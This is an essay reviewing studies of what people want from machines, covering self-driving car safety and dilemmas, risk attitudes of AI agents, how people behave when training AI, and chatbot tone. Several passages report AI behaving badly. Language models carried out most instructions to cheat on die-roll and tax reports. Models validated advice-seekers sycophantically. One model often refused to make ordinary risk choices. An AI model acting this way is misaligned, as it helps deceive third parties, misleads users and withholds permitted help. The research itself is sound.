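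People also underestimate how dangerous human driving is. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a representative survey of 1,000 people in the UK from December 2024. On average, respondents guessed that 11,402 people had been killed or seriously injured on the country's roads in 2023, when the true figure was 29,711. British law requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, and respondents said whether they would use vehicles that were less safe than that, as safe, or safer. Only 3.7% would use one that was slightly less safe, 36.8% one that was exactly as safe, and 56.5% one that was slightly safer. The share reached three in four only for a vehicle "much safer" than a careful and competent driver.

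In a second British survey, from February 2025, a promise of 10% fewer deaths and serious injuries nearly doubled the share of people who supported the widespread introduction of automated vehicles, compared with a promise of no change. When Shariff and colleagues asked Americans whether they would ride in one, a 10% improvement seemed to count for almost nothing. The surveys differ in country and date, but they also asked different questions, and a person can want safer cars on the roads without wanting to ride in one that is only a little safer.

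The British government has come closest to finding out what people want after thinking it over. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people attended six workshops, where they questioned experts, looked at accident figures and sorted example situations. The share who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable standard for judging automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Most rejected the average driver as the standard, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it meant better than average. One participant wanted a higher standard still: "I don't think it should be based on humans and what humans do."

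So participants still wanted better-than-average driving after a day's discussion. The rise in support is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers showed participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver above the average one. Some people may have changed their minds about what the phrase meant rather than about the cars. The accident figures mostly reinforced what participants already thought of human drivers. People who considered most drivers careful thought the number of casualties was small for the amount of driving, and people who didn't thought it was large.

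Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars as the technology developed over those years, but more comfortable with automated trains and subways.

### One life for four

Even a machine that rarely crashes may sometimes have to choose between harming one person and harming another. Researchers study such choices with versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can redirect a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Philosophers call it utilitarian reasoning to favour redirecting the trolley because fewer people would die, and deontological reasoning to favour leaving it alone because of a rule against killing bystanders, even to save others.

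In 2015, Bertram Malle's research group compared judgements of permissibility and blame for people and robots. In their story, a repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine can save four miners on a runaway train by switching it onto a side rail, where it will kill another miner. Participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for the robot. They blamed the repairman considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but this difference was smaller or reversed for the robot. If the result were robust, it would mean that people want machines to sacrifice one person to save four even though they would rather not see a person do so.

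The same group soon found that this result depended on the robot's appearance and the story's wording. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story. People judged a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human, but they did not do so for a robot with a humanoid body. The researchers also report that the difference can disappear when the text draws attention to the victims, for example by describing the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner" rather than switching it onto a side rail. An engineer who relied on the original result would need to know how the robot looked and how the news would describe the accident.

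*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) addresses the question more directly, in two studies. In the first, 184 people watched virtual reality scenes in which a car had to swerve towards one of two groups. The choice was between adults and a smaller group that included children, between two people in the road and one on the pavement, or between pedestrians and the people in the car. Participants saw both outcomes and chose the more acceptable one. Across the two studies, people judged human drivers and self-driving cars in largely the same way, but they preferred more strongly that the self-driving car minimise harm. Malle found a larger difference in the same direction.

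Other experiments found no reliable difference between the choices people favoured for humans and for machines. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, had 360 people rate crashes in which either the person in the vehicle died or one, two or five pedestrians did. People rated an action better the more lives it spared, whether a human or a machine was driving. The first experiment suggested that the number of lives mattered more for machines, and that people rated human drivers more favourably for sacrificing their own lives, but neither pattern was reliable in the second. In both experiments, people rated every action as less justifiable when an autonomous vehicle took it than when a human driver did. This gap shrank but did not disappear when the vehicle was named Alina and described as if it had thoughts.

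Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, ran three experiments with 626 people in total. In the trolley experiment, 195 students read about a railway worker or an AI program that either switched the track or didn't. Switching the track made no significant difference to any rating, but the students gave the AI program a lower moral rating than the worker (53 against 62 out of 100) and blamed it more (44 against 32). In the footbridge experiment, saving five people meant pushing someone to their death. Pushing the person affected the ratings a great deal, but whether a human or an AI did it made no significant difference.

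A third experiment used both stories. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, people again blamed the AI more in the trolley story. They also found its actions less permissible, which they hadn't in the first experiment, but the difference in moral ratings disappeared. Blame was the only measure on which the AI did worse in both the first and third experiments. The first two experiments don't show that students wanted the AI to choose differently from the railway worker.

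### When harsher judgement becomes a different wish

A penalty that applies equally to every option gives an engineer no reason to prefer one over another, though it may be a reason to keep the machine out of the decision altogether. Experiments on medical decisions found a penalty that applies to only one option, which is more informative.

In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues report eight experiments with 5,837 people, mostly about patients who were unconscious. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. They objected even if the AI only recommended it. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and also for active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator because the patient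 demanded it.

This is evidence about how people want machines to behave, because they accepted a machine that continued treatment as readily as a human who did, and objected more to the machine only when it withdrew treatment. It also fits badly with the idea that people simply want machines to be utilitarian. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the patient's autonomy matters, so an AI that carries out a patient's request may be more acceptable than one that decides for a patient who can't speak. Part of the objection came from believing that the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself, so people might object less to a system they knew to be good at the job.

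People don't always blame machines more harshly than humans, either. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using cases from driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted on their own and both contributed to harm. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and they blamed humans and machines about equally for doing so. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

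These results may differ from those of the trolley studies because the stories differ. When a driver or a car breaks a clear rule, people can use the violation to decide whom to blame. In a dilemma, every option kills someone and no rule determines the right choice, so people's general unease about machines can affect their answers more. This would explain most of the conflict between the findings, but no experiment here tests it by varying both the rule violation and the dilemma.

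People's standards for humans and machines are more alike than different when it comes to which action to take. In traffic dilemmas, people generally want a self-driving car to harm fewer people, and they want the same from a human driver, though perhaps slightly less firmly. What people say a driver should do can differ from what they do themselves, but in the virtual-reality driving experiments that Kallioinen and colleagues review, drivers also tend to endanger fewer lives, even if that means sacrificing their own. In one experiment they cite, however, people who programmed a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people who drove in a simulator.

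### Owner, passenger and pedestrian

People's views on whom a self-driving car should protect depend on whether they expect to be riding in it. The best-known demonstration is a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of others, and wanted other people to buy them, but they preferred a car for themselves that protected its passengers at all costs.

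These people weren't necessarily confused, because each is better off if other people's cars minimise deaths and their own car puts its passengers first. But if everyone buys the car that protects its passengers, the roads fill with cars that nobody approves of as a member of the public. A manufacturer that learned only from its customers' purchases would build those cars, while one that learned only from opinion surveys might build cars that customers refuse to buy.

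Kallioinen and colleagues had each person watch the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Those in the road as pedestrians preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than them. Yet they didn't favour themselves over other pedestrians, so self-preservation can't be the whole explanation. They may have felt that people who ride in a car should carry the risk it creates. The effect was stronger for human drivers than for self-driving cars.

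The guidelines of the German government's ethics commission on automated driving similarly state that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. They also forbid cars to choose between victims by age or other personal features. This second rule conflicts with a widespread public preference, which does not by itself settle what a machine ought to do. In an analysis of more than 40 million judgements about imaginary crashes, which Kallioinen and colleagues cite, people generally preferred cars to spare the young over the old.

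Real cars will seldom face a clear choice between two groups, but Bonnefon and colleagues argue that the dilemmas stand for conflicts that appear only across many journeys. Suppose automated cars cut the total number of deaths, but a larger share of those who die are pedestrians. A decision about how much room to leave beside a pavement, repeated millions of times, has moved risk from one group to another, even though no single car chose a victim. A passenger in a hurry and a parent walking beside the road may want different distances, and the same person may be in either position on different days.

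For this reason, a description of "wanted machine behaviour" is incomplete unless it includes who wants the behaviour and from which position. Kallioinen and colleagues mention a proposal that the conflict Bonnefon found might resolve if people explicitly considered both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position. Considering both would be a way to move from what people want to what they endorse, though people might still disagree.

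### Taking risks for someone else

Software that books, buys or invests for a person also takes risks on their behalf, though usually no one's life is at stake. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude to risk should guide such AI agents, meaning systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

Their example is two people, Nate and Kate, who are choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both would enjoy the fashionable one more than twice as much, and both put the chance of getting in at 50%. Decision theory compares such options by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up:

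$$EU(A) = \sum_i u(A|S_i)\,p(S_i)$$

$u(A|S_i)$ is the value of taking action $A$ if the state of the world is $S_i$, and $p(S_i)$ is the probability of that state. Suppose dinner is worth 10 at the fashionable restaurant, 4 at the mediocre one and 0 if they get no table. With a 0.5 chance of a table, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than the certain 4. Nate takes the gamble and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. They agree about the food and the odds, and differ only in how much weight they give to a bad outcome. An assistant booking for either of them would need information about that weight as well as their tastes and the odds.

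Most people are at least somewhat like Kate. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, taking the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so anyone who maximised expected utility would have to take it both times or refuse it both times. Most people refuse it when they would be giving up a guaranteed $1 million. A machine that maximised expected utility couldn't choose as they do in both cases, however well it knew how much its user valued money.

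Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent's attitude to risk. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude, so it gambles only if the user would. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to achieve good outcomes, and its developer sets the attitude or restricts it to a narrow range. Human professions include both arrangements. A personal assistant works out with the client how to act, while a lawyer must also follow professional standards that the client can't waive.

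The argument for matching agents to their users' attitudes to risk is that people judge what an agent does for them partly by the chances it took, and will distrust one that gambles when they wouldn't. Others argue for limiting the risks agents can take, because reckless users would otherwise get reckless agents, which could harm other people and leave it unclear who was responsible. Developers may also face legal claims and damage to their reputation.

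The proxy design comes close to the matching assumption if the agent learns its attitude to risk from the risks its user takes. An agent that learned from a user who gambles for fun every weekend would also gamble with that user's pension, which the user may not want. Even if the agent copied the user's wishes accurately, its attitude would be suitable only while the user bears the consequences. That is nearly true when the agent books a restaurant table. When it drives a car or runs a company's accounts, other people bear much of the risk and have no say in the user's attitude.

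Agents already have attitudes to risk, whether or not anyone chose them. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and raised the sure payment until each model switched to it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, which shows some aversion to risk. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which the researchers count as neutral. Many of the newest models treated choices as purely numerical and gave surprisingly little weight to the stakes or to legal and moral constraints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk and more sensitive to the situation, while Opus 5.5 was so averse that it often refused to choose. A user with Kate's ordinary caution could find the purely numerical models too bold and Opus 5.5 too timid to be useful.

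## How people act when they know a machine will copy or represent them

In the country-road experiment, the researchers secretly recorded people's steering, so nobody had a reason to steer differently for the machine's sake, whereas the owner of a car with a "learn my style" button does. People who know that a machine will copy them, or act in their name, may depart from their habits, but their new behavior may not show exactly what they want from the machine either.

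It helps to separate doing, showing and programming. Doing is acting for oneself, and showing is acting so that someone else can learn from it. Programming here means deciding in advance what a machine will do on one's behalf, which can be done without code by choosing a setting or writing an instruction. The tailgater might stay one second behind the car in front while commuting, stay two seconds behind with the learning button on, and pick one and a half seconds from a menu. An engineer would then have three following distances from the same person for the same road, and each would make the car drive differently.

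Most experiments on this subject randomly assign different people to each activity and compare the groups. It is reasonable to infer that a single person would behave differently from one activity to the next in the same way, but these experiments don't test this directly.

### Turning down money to teach a machine

The clearest evidence that people change their behaviour to teach a machine comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, giving up money to punish a proposer who treats them unfairly.

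In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers for splitting $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The responder's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them of this in every round with a picture of a webcam.

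The people who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers significantly more often than those who didn't (p = .01), but the two groups treated fair offers alike. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

These people may have wanted better offers for themselves in the later session, where the bonus was three times as large. A second experiment, with 339 people, tested this by adding a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group also rejected more unfair offers than people who weren't training an AI (p < .001), and it did not differ detectably from the group that expected to meet its own AI.

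Participants gave up little money by rejecting offers. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to give up larger sums. They also suggest that participants may have hoped other people would train a fair AI for them in return.

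Participants didn't know how the AI would learn from their choices, so their rejections can be interpreted in more than one way. Rejections would push the AI towards more generous offers if it learned which offers people accept, but would teach it to turn down money if it learned to imitate responders. Someone who rejects $2 as negative feedback, to make a future proposer fairer, may not want any machine to copy the rejection.

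*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five ultimatum-game experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Across the experiments, people changed their choices to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour, and the researchers conclude that it had become a habit.

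An engineer therefore can't recover people's ordinary behaviour just by switching off the learning mode and recording again, because teaching the machine has changed how they act, at least for a while. Habit may not be the only reason, since people also like to be consistent and may have repeated the answers they remembered giving.

### Reflex or decision

In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool is cautious about concluding that people feel responsible for making AI fair. The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives. He said participants "could just be taking the easy way out," and he thinks the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair.

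In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) examined this by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, participants again responded to offers, but now their responses trained an AI that would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. Participants rejected unfair offers, although accepting every low offer would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers, which those who expected to face it could then exploit. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI.

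The result rules out clever profit-seeking as the main motive. It is weaker evidence that people weren't thinking, because someone could also reflect carefully and decide that a fair machine is worth losing a few cents. The rejections would look the same whether they were a reflex or a considered choice. A considered choice comes closer to showing the behaviour that people endorse for machines, since people who rejected by reflex might not stand by their decision after learning what they had taught the machine.

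### Deciding before the moment comes

Programming a machine also seems to make people less selfish in some situations. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch ran five computerised experiments on social dilemmas with 1,225 people. In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate.

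Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played with three others. Ten times, their simulated cars stopped and each person chose whether to have the air conditioner on for comfort or off to help the environment. They could not discuss the choice. Half of the participants decided in the moment, and the other half programmed their car's decision in advance. Those who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to choose to have the air conditioner off, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

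Earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect people to show less concern for others when an AI represented them, Gratch explains in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). They were surprised to find the opposite, and now think that programming a machine makes selfish short-term rewards less salient. For example, a driver deciding at a red light notices the heat, but someone deciding beforehand can pay more attention to other people.

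Carne summarises the other four experiments, which tested this explanation and its limits, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. The second supported the explanation, because short-term rewards mattered less to people who programmed their cars, and they cooperated more as a result. In the third, people could reprogram their cars along the way and still cooperated more, so the effect didn't depend on being bound to a decision. In the fourth, people adjusted their programs to how the other players behaved, and in the fifth, the effect appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports that people who programmed a vehicle in advance cooperated more than people who interacted directly.

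An earlier set of experiments suggests that the machine itself has very little effect. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), people played the ultimatum game either directly or by instructing a software agent. Those who used an agent offered more money as proposers and rejected more unfair offers as responders. The researchers then added a group that had no agent but said in advance how they would answer every possible offer. Like the agent group, these people rejected more unfair offers than people who played directly.

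People may tell a machine to act differently from how they act themselves because they decide on its behaviour in advance. A tailgater who sets the car's following distance at breakfast might also choose a longer distance for their own driving if they had to decide at breakfast and keep to it. The remaining gap between how they drive and how they want the car to drive would not show that they hold machines to a special standard.

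De Melo and colleagues describe all these choices as fairer, but that description fits the offers more clearly than the rejections. In their fourth experiment, people bargained over several issues with a counterpart who kept making unfair offers, and those who had programmed an agent were less likely to reach an agreement. A person might admire this firmness in principle but later wish the agent had accepted the deal.

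The two research groups found the same behaviour but explained it in opposite ways. Treiman's group attributes the extra rejections to intuition, while de Melo's group attributes them to a broader perspective that comes from thinking ahead. Both could be right about their own participants, since Treiman's were answering live offers in front of a picture of a webcam and de Melo's were planning for offers that hadn't arrived.

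### When an interface makes cheating easier

People can also behave worse when they program a machine to act for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

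| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each roll | 95% |
| By rules | State what the machine should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| By training data | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

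A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they could instruct the machine, and the rates among those who delegated were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as liars, which discourages them from cheating. Someone who writes a rule telling a machine to report a one as a six has to state the lie explicitly, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and avoid thinking about them.

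The percentages make the methods look more comparable than they are. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. People who set it at random would be "honest" about 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. Choosing at random among the three sets of examples would give 33%. A dial with "maximize profit" printed at one end may also suggest that the experimenters consider profit a legitimate goal. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so scoring alone doesn't explain the difference.

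The 95% may also be unusually high because the die appeared on the participant's screen. People report more honestly in this version of the task than when they roll a real die in private. With a private die, more people might have cheated in person, making the gap smaller.

The researchers had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules for the machine. These participants couldn't claim not to know what the machine would do, yet a quarter still told it to cheat. People may find it easier to lie through a machine, even when they explicitly tell it to lie.

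Very little of this seems to depend on the delegate being a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, and also reported rolls themselves. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. In a fourth study, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they intended humans to declare.

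The larger difference was in how often agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all since superseded, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. A person who gives another person a dishonest instruction may be relying, perhaps without realising it, on the chance that they will refuse. The same instruction leads to more cheating when it is given to an obedient machine.

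After trying these options, 74% of participants in both the third and fourth studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. This leaves some doubt about whether people would stand by the instructions they gave, although boredom or distrust of the agents could also explain this preference.

### What decides the direction

The temptation to run the air conditioner and the discomfort of misreporting a die roll are both strongest in the moment, so deciding in advance may weaken both. People find it easier to think of others when they aren't feeling the heat, and easier to lie when they don't have to type a false number. Programming a machine would then make people more considerate when their immediate impulse is selfish, but less honest when their immediate impulse is to tell the truth.

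How precisely people must specify the behaviour probably matters too. In the air-conditioning dilemma, participants chose an action with an obvious meaning. The profit dial let people ask for an outcome without choosing the lie that would produce it. People who select a representative don't have to specify any behaviour, and they can be just as selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people deciding how much to give away tended to pick the human agents who would give the least. Köbis and colleagues found that people who chose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

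This account fits most of the results, but the experiments can't confirm it because they used different temptations, victims and ways of giving instructions. A direct test would compare two versions of the air-conditioning dilemma, one where people set a dial from "maximize comfort" to "protect the environment" and one where they choose between on and off. If the account is right, some of the extra cooperation should disappear when people use the dial.

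The die-roll results are an exception to the idea that it is safer for engineers to ask people what a machine should do than to copy what people do. A machine that imitated the participants who reported in person would have been honest almost every time, while one that took its goal from the dial would usually have cheated.

### Contaminated data or better evidence?

Treiman and colleagues treat the changed behaviour as a problem for AI that tries to learn people's preferences without bias. Research on teaching suggests that it can also help AI learn. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how people demonstrate a task to teach it, and compares this with simply performing the task. In two experiments, people who were teaching changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. Standard reward inference also learned better from their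 demonstrations than from ordinary performance of the task.

The reason is that ordinary behaviour is often ambiguous. The model is Bayesian, meaning that the learner updates its beliefs according to how probable an action would be under each possible goal:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{action}\mid g)\,P(g)}$$

In an invented example, a car learns from a driver who cares about cyclists either a great deal or hardly at all, and it starts with equal probabilities for the two. Drivers who care move fully into the next lane to pass a cyclist 20% of the time, and drivers who don't care do so 2% of the time. After one ordinary pass, the car's estimate of the chance that this driver cares is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98), or about 45%. After one wide pass, it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. A driver who cares and wants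 the car to learn this should therefore pass wide while teaching it, even though they normally do so only 20% of the time.

The wide pass is exaggerated, but it is still good evidence that the driver wants cyclists to be safe. It is poor evidence that the driver wants the car to change lanes every time it passes one. A system that infers goals can learn from the pass if it doesn't assume the driver normally passes that way, while a system that imitates actions will copy the exaggeration.

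Whether an altered demonstration is bad data therefore depends on its use. It is a poor guide to what human drivers will do, which an automated car must predict to share the road with them. For deciding how the car itself should drive, it may be better evidence than a secret recording, because the person was at least trying to show how the car should drive. Relying on the matching assumption means inferring people's wishes for a machine from their habits, and a lesson shows those wishes more directly.

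But people who teach machines can have malicious or selfish aims. When Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations, users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic language, and the company shut it down within 16 hours, as Treiman and colleagues recount. Ordinary car owners could also distort what a machine learns, though less visibly. Many people want their own car to protect them and everyone else's to be self-sacrificing, so owners may teach a car differently if they know that only their own car is learning than if they are training a whole fleet.

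An engineer who collects demonstrations should record whether each person knew a machine would learn from them, what they believed it would learn, and who would have to live with the result. The engineer should also have the same person drive with the car's learning mode on and with it off. If a driver stays one second behind the car ahead on a normal commute but two seconds behind when the car is learning, they may want the car to leave more room than they do, or they may be exaggerating to teach it. Letting them ride in the finished car at both distances would help to tell which.

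## Conversation: politeness, warmth and honesty

Suppose someone shows a friend a dull poem they wrote, and the friend says "Oh, I love it!" The reply is warm, spares the poet's feelings, and is false. A chatbot could copy all three qualities or only some of them. For example, it could discuss the poem warmly but still name its faults, or praise it in a flat tone. People may want a machine to talk like a person in some of these respects but not others, so tone, courtesy and honesty each need separate evidence.

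### How human should a machine sound?

Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, retrained three small models to talk more like people. Voters compared each one with its original version and picked the retrained model as the more human-sounding 80% to 90% of the time. Nobody asked the voters which reply they would rather receive, so the result doesn't show that users want replies that sound human, as some developers assume. Tests of how closely a personalised car copies its owner's driving have the same flaw.

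Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, tested the assumption with a measure of human-like tone. They took a text $s$ and calculated how probable GPT-2, an early language model, found it after "He said" or "She said", compared with after "It said":

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

A positive score means the words suit a person better than a thing. For example, "Hello!" scores above zero and a line of computer code scores below zero. The scores broadly matched the judgements of four people who read samples of the texts and marked which ones sounded human.

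This is a narrow sense of "human-like". Texts that use the word "I" and show warmth tend to score high, while those with long words and analytical language tend to score low. A chatty message therefore scores higher than an encyclopaedia article, even though people write both. Someone who prefers low-scoring replies may want a machine to talk the way people write rather than the way they speak.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to several large collections of text, which differ in what they compare.

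| Collection | What it compares | Who chose between the texts |
|---|---|---|
| HC3, Persuasion | Human and machine answers to the same prompts | No choice used |
| LMSys, PRISM | Machine replies | People chatting with the models |
| HH-RLHF | Machine replies | Paid raters |
| UltraFeedback | Machine replies | Another AI model |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Comments by people on Reddit | Reddit users |

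People wrote in a more human-like tone than machines answering the same prompts. In every collection that records a choice between texts, the preferred texts were slightly less human-like on average than the rejected ones. The largest difference, about 4%, was in PRISM, where about 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with more than 20 models, often about values or controversial subjects. When a user had only said hello, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, though that difference could be due to chance.

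None of these collections measures the gap directly. LMSys, PRISM and HH-RLHF record which of several machine replies people liked best, and all of those replies may have sounded less human than a person's would have. UltraFeedback doesn't record human choices. The Reddit collection suggests that part of the effect has nothing to do with machines, since readers also preferred less chatty comments there, and people wrote all of them.

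The preferred replies may also have come from better models. In several of the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, a weak early model wrote the chatty reply and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, wrote the plain one. For a fairer test, they retrained a single model to sound less human and showed people its replies beside the original's, on 500 prompts where the tone clearly differed. People preferred the plainer reply 40% of the time and the original 36%, which is not a reliable difference. Some liked the plainer replies for being "less wordy", while others liked the original's for being "friendly" and "engaging".

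*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that tone mattered little. In an experiment, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel and read an AI's advice about it, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how good they thought the advice was or how willing they were to ask the AI again.

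An average can also hide preferences about particular kinds of warmth. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to score the PRISM replies for separate qualities. Users gave much higher ratings to well-reasoned and nuanced replies, slightly higher ratings to compassionate ones, and lower ratings to those that told a personal story. People may like a machine to show concern for them but not to talk about itself.

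### Human writing against machine writing

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly by comparing machine text with human text. Ten language-technology researchers judged texts in their native languages (Chinese, Russian or Arabic). They could choose a human text, a machine text, a second machine text from a prompt that asked for a more human style, or none of them. They chose the human text about half the time.

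Readers' choices varied with how well they could tell human from machine text. They recognised human answers and student essays in Chinese almost perfectly, and generally preferred them. They were worse with Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, where they chose the machine text at least two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that readers favour human writing when they can recognise it, and otherwise tend to like machine writing better.

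The evidence that readers prefer machine writing when they don't recognise it is weaker than it looks. Two of the three texts came from machines, so a reader choosing at random would pick the human text only a third of the time. Choosing it half the time shows some preference for it. The human essays also tended to be more coherent and sincere than the machine ones. Readers could both recognise and enjoy an essay for those qualities, which would explain the link between recognising human text and preferring it.

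Readers in a later study mostly recognised the machine's answers and still preferred them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, paired machine answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and from Reddit. For each of 134 pairs, 100 people said which answer looked more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. The machine's answer looked less human in 93.3% of the pairs, but readers preferred it in 60.4%, with a margin of error from 52% to 68%. Chance would have given 50%.

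This conflicts with the earlier study's results for Chinese answers, some of which also came from Zhihu. The later study used newer models, and "like or endorse" may mean something different from preferring a text. Its human answers also came from a collection that included unpopular ones, so the machine answers may have been compared with weak ones. Zhang and colleagues add that asking both questions together could have affected the responses.

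Looking machine-made didn't seem to be why people liked the machine's answers, either. The researchers tested a version with fewer passages of laboured reasoning. It looked more human than the real answer in 31% of pairs, up from 7%, and won 67% of the preferences. The rise in preference was within the margin of error, but the machine kept its lead when it sounded more human.

Being told who wrote a text affects people's judgments more clearly than guessing does. In another of their 2026 experiments, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people advice written by an AI and told about half of them that a person had written it. That half rated the advice higher, trusted the adviser more and were more willing to come back than the others. This preference is about who gives the advice, so a machine can't satisfy it by sounding human unless it also misleads people about what it is.

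These experiments compare a machine's replies with replies written by other people. None of them had participants write a reply themselves and then choose the one they would want from a machine, as the driving experiments did by putting drivers in the passenger seat. The evidence suggests that people often want clearer and better-organised answers than strangers give them online, and have no strong general preference for a machine to sound human or mechanical.

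### Sparing people's feelings

Machines and people differ much more in courtesy. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. A courteous speaker protects the listener's face by affirming it or by not challenging it. Taken too far, this becomes a form of sycophancy, even if the speaker makes no factual error. For example, a chatbot can flatter someone who asks for advice just by taking their side.

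*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from 11 models with replies people had written to the same 3,027 requests for advice. An AI model labelled the replies, and its labels mostly agreed with those of human experts.

| What the reply did | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the asker's feelings or views | 22% | 72% |
| Avoided giving direct guidance | 21% | 84% |
| Accepted the asker's framing of the problem | 60% | 88% |

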